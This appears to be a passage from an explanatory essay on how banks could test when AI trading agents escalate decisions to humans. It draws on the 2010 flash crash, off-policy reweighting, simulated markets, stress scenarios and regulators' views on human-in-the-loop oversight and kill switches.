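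The third row is easy to get wrong. Suppose a desk holds $10 million of shares, and on Monday its agent hedges $4 million of them. On Tuesday the agent leaves the hedge alone and the market falls 3%, so the desk loses $180,000, just within its $200,000 limit. The bank wants to know what would have happened if the agent had escalated on Monday and the trader had rejected the hedge. If the bank replays the saved record, in which the agent does nothing on Tuesday, it gets a loss of $300,000 and an exception. But an agent that started Tuesday without a hedge might have proposed one, or escalated again. To find out, the bank has to run the agent again from the unhedged portfolio.

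### When many firms' agents stop at once

The joint report also describes something close to a mass escalation. Many firms normally stand ready to buy and sell shares using automated systems. As the E-mini fell, many of these systems paused automatically so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. Some of the firms then quoted worse prices, and others left the market. With few buyers and sellers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values shortly before, including some sales at a penny a share.

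Each firm had good reason to stop and ask a human, and a replay of any one firm's decisions would probably have shown that pausing was the right decision. The damage came from many firms pausing at once. Suppose 20 firms each offer to buy 500 contracts, 10,000 in total. If one firm pauses, the market can still absorb a sale of 4,000 contracts. If 15 pause, offers for only 2,500 contracts remain, and the price has to fall until someone else is willing to buy the rest.

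Agents built on the same few language models may be even more likely to act together. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee repeated the concern in November 2026 and said the harm could arise even if every system worked as intended.

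The risk is mostly in the future. Business Quarter describes a survey of UK financial firms in which 80% used agents to support decisions that humans still controlled, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Traders consider agentic traders a long way off (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

An agent's behavior while it waits for an answer may affect the market more than the escalation itself. If each agent cancels all its orders, a thousand simultaneous escalations remove a thousand sets of orders. If each keeps smaller orders in place, some buyers remain, but each bank takes on more risk. A bank can't find the right balance from its own records because it doesn't know its competitors' thresholds. A regulator could collect those thresholds and check how many agents would stop at the same price.

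### Whether past crises are a guide to the next one

The economist Jon Danielsson made a broader case against learning about crises from past data in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002). In calm markets, people trade for many different reasons and their trades largely cancel out, so price changes look random. In a crisis they start to act alike, and many sell because others are selling. The process that generates the prices has changed, so statistics from the calm period are little help in understanding the crisis. Danielsson added that a risk model can stop working once regulators require all firms to use it, because the firms' common response becomes a source of risk.

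The same could happen to an escalation rule. In March 2020, a rule to escalate whenever the VIX doubled would have given a useful warning. If every bank adopted it, many agents would stop trading at the same time whenever the VIX doubled, and records from before the rule would not show the result.

Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, answered similar criticism of VaR in the 1990s by arguing that an imprecise measure of risk is better than none. The 2007–2009 crisis partly supports this, since the GARCH forecasts were too low but mostly had fewer exceptions than the banks' own VaR.

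Recognising a crisis is also easier than forecasting its losses, because crises tend to share warning signs such as high volatility and a shortage of buyers. But these signs help only if there is time to notice them, and a rule that checks volatility each evening would have run too late to help on 6 May 2010.

Danielsson's argument therefore weakens a good replay result much more than a bad one. If an agent fails to escalate in replays of 2008 and 2020, that fault will probably matter again, but escalating correctly in both shows only that it can handle those two crises.

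### Reweighting recorded decisions

Statisticians have a way to estimate how a new decision rule would have done from decisions made under an old one, known as off-policy evaluation. The simplest version gives each recorded decision the weight

w = probability of that action under the new rule / probability of that action under the old rule.

Suppose that in 1,000 similar situations the old agent randomly chose to act alone 20% of the time, and 4 of those 200 solo decisions breached the loss limit. If a new agent would act alone 60% of the time, each recorded solo decision gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the bank should expect about 12 breaches from the new agent. The random audit of solo decisions uses the same principle, since each missed escalation it finds represents several others.

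The method fails for actions the old agent never took. If the old agent always escalated in a situation, the denominator is zero and there are no outcomes to reweight. This is normal for an agent with a fixed threshold. The bank could use a model to fill the gap, but the answer would depend on the model instead of the records.

Actions the old agent rarely took are almost as much of a problem. If it acted alone in ten of 1,000 crisis situations and the new agent always would, each of those ten outcomes has a weight of 100. The estimate is then 100 breaches if one of the ten was a breach, and zero if none were. Weights also multiply when decisions affect one another, so five linked decisions with a weight of 3 each have a combined weight of 243.

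Even with plenty of data, reweighting one bank's decisions leaves the rest of the market's behavior as recorded. The exchange's rules triggered the pause on 6 May automatically, so no comparable record exists of that moment without a pause.

### Simulated markets and how to check them

A simulated market can respond to the agent. Programs representing banks, funds and high-frequency traders send orders to a model of an exchange, and the price depends on all their orders. The bank can simulate the same afternoon with an escalation at 2:40, at 2:45 or not at all, and can let other firms' agents escalate too.

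Central banks have started to build such markets. Project Logos, which involves the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation for central banks, uses AI agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden said the project examines which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and could test safeguards such as a market-wide halt. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs.

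It is hard to know whether to believe the simulation. Researchers usually check that its prices share general features of real ones, such as large moves being more common than under a normal distribution and volatile days clustering. This check is weak because very different models can pass it, such as one where the crash might start with a large sale and one where it might start with traders reacting to bad news.

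Testing whether the simulation reproduces the effect of an intervention is more informative. A bank could set up its model with data from before 6 May 2010, add the sale and its 9% rule, and see whether prices crash and whether a five-second pause reverses the fall. If the model fails, the bank should not use it to decide how much authority an agent gets. If it passes, it has matched only one event, and its designers already knew the outcome. Any language models that play the traders may also have been trained on accounts of the crash, which is another case of the look-ahead problem.

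Since nobody knows which explanation of the crash is right, the bank should run several models that each assume a different one. If early escalation reduces losses in all of them, the finding doesn't depend on which of those explanations is right. If it helps only when a large sale starts the crash, the result depends on that assumption.

### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario tests how the agent would behave in conditions the bank makes up. For example, shares and government bonds might both fall by 6% within ten minutes while 99% of buy orders disappear, the news feed fails and reviewers take 15 minutes to answer. No past crisis combined all of these, so this approach partly answers Danielsson's objection. It also doesn't require a theory of how likely the scenario is.

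That last advantage is also a limitation. Without probabilities, the bank can find failures but can't calculate an exception rate or tell whether an agent is calibrated. The people who write the scenarios may also overlook the danger that matters, as many risk managers did before 2007.

Scenarios can include other firms if they run in rounds. Breeden described the Bank of England's experience with exercises in which firms learn of each other's actions and respond again. A bank could do this on a small scale by presenting its agent with a shock, estimating how the market might look if most other agents responded the same way, and then asking the agent for its next decision.

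### Live trials in which the agent only advises

A bank can also run the agent on live data without letting it trade. The agent records what it would do and whether it would escalate, while a trader makes every decision. Like other live tests, this avoids look-ahead, and the agent has to handle the bank's real data feeds, including late and missing prices. The bank risks little, as long as the trader doesn't rely too heavily on the agent's advice.

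Such a trial can show whether the agent's stated risks match what happens and whether it would escalate when experienced traders become worried, but not how the market would have reacted to trades the agent never made.

The trial also tests the trader under the wrong conditions. A trader who makes every decision knows the portfolio and has been watching the market all day. Once the agent trades alone, the same trader may receive one escalation a month, with a few minutes to understand a position the agent built. A successful trial is therefore poor evidence of how well the trader will handle those escalations. The bank could have the agent send its escalations to a colleague who has not been following the market, then compare the colleague's answers with the trader's.

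UK regulators already treat the human as part of what firms should test. QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* quotes the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) definition of an AI system, which covers human involvement and controls as well as the model. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, draws partly on live testing.

### Regulators' doubts about a human in the loop

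A "human in the loop" is usually a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought keeping people accountable for the whole process was more important than having them check individual outputs. Breeden said that relying on a human for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic".

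The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports similar doubts in the industry. Participants said that agents challenged both the idea of a human in the loop and the usual way of validating models. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members expected the human-in-the-loop idea to come under more strain as agents moved from back offices into markets.

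Regulators still support human oversight, and the doubts mainly concern whether a person can approve each action. Oversight is among the 12 practices in the FSB's draft guidance (Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions*, 2026). The European Banking Authority has pressed for more of it, working with national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately supervise processes run by AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, called for an AI "kill switch" (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

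The flash crash supports those doubts. Suppose an agent had escalated a small sale at 2:44:28 and a trader had approved it a minute later, which would be quick. The approval would have arrived at 2:45:28, when the price was at its low for the day. If the trader had judged the sale by the price in the escalation message, the desk would have sold near the bottom. Stopping the market in time required an automatic rule.

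A bank needs to test how long its reviewers take to answer, how far the market moves in the meantime, and whether they notice that the agent's proposal is out of date. This is best done with an unannounced drill in a simulated market that keeps moving while the reviewer thinks. The bank can then rerun the simulation with its automatic default in place of the reviewer. If the reviewer's decisions do no better than the default, escalating in a fast market has no benefit, and the bank should improve the default or limit what the agent may trade.

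Kill switches need drills as well, because stopping an agent can leave a job half done. If the fund company had switched off its program at the pause, it would still have had 40,000 contracts to sell, leaving about $2.2 billion of its shares without the protection it wanted. Someone would have had to decide within minutes whether to resume the sale, at what speed and at what price. A drill should continue after the agent is stopped, until staff have found the unfinished orders, worked out the remaining risk and decided what to do.
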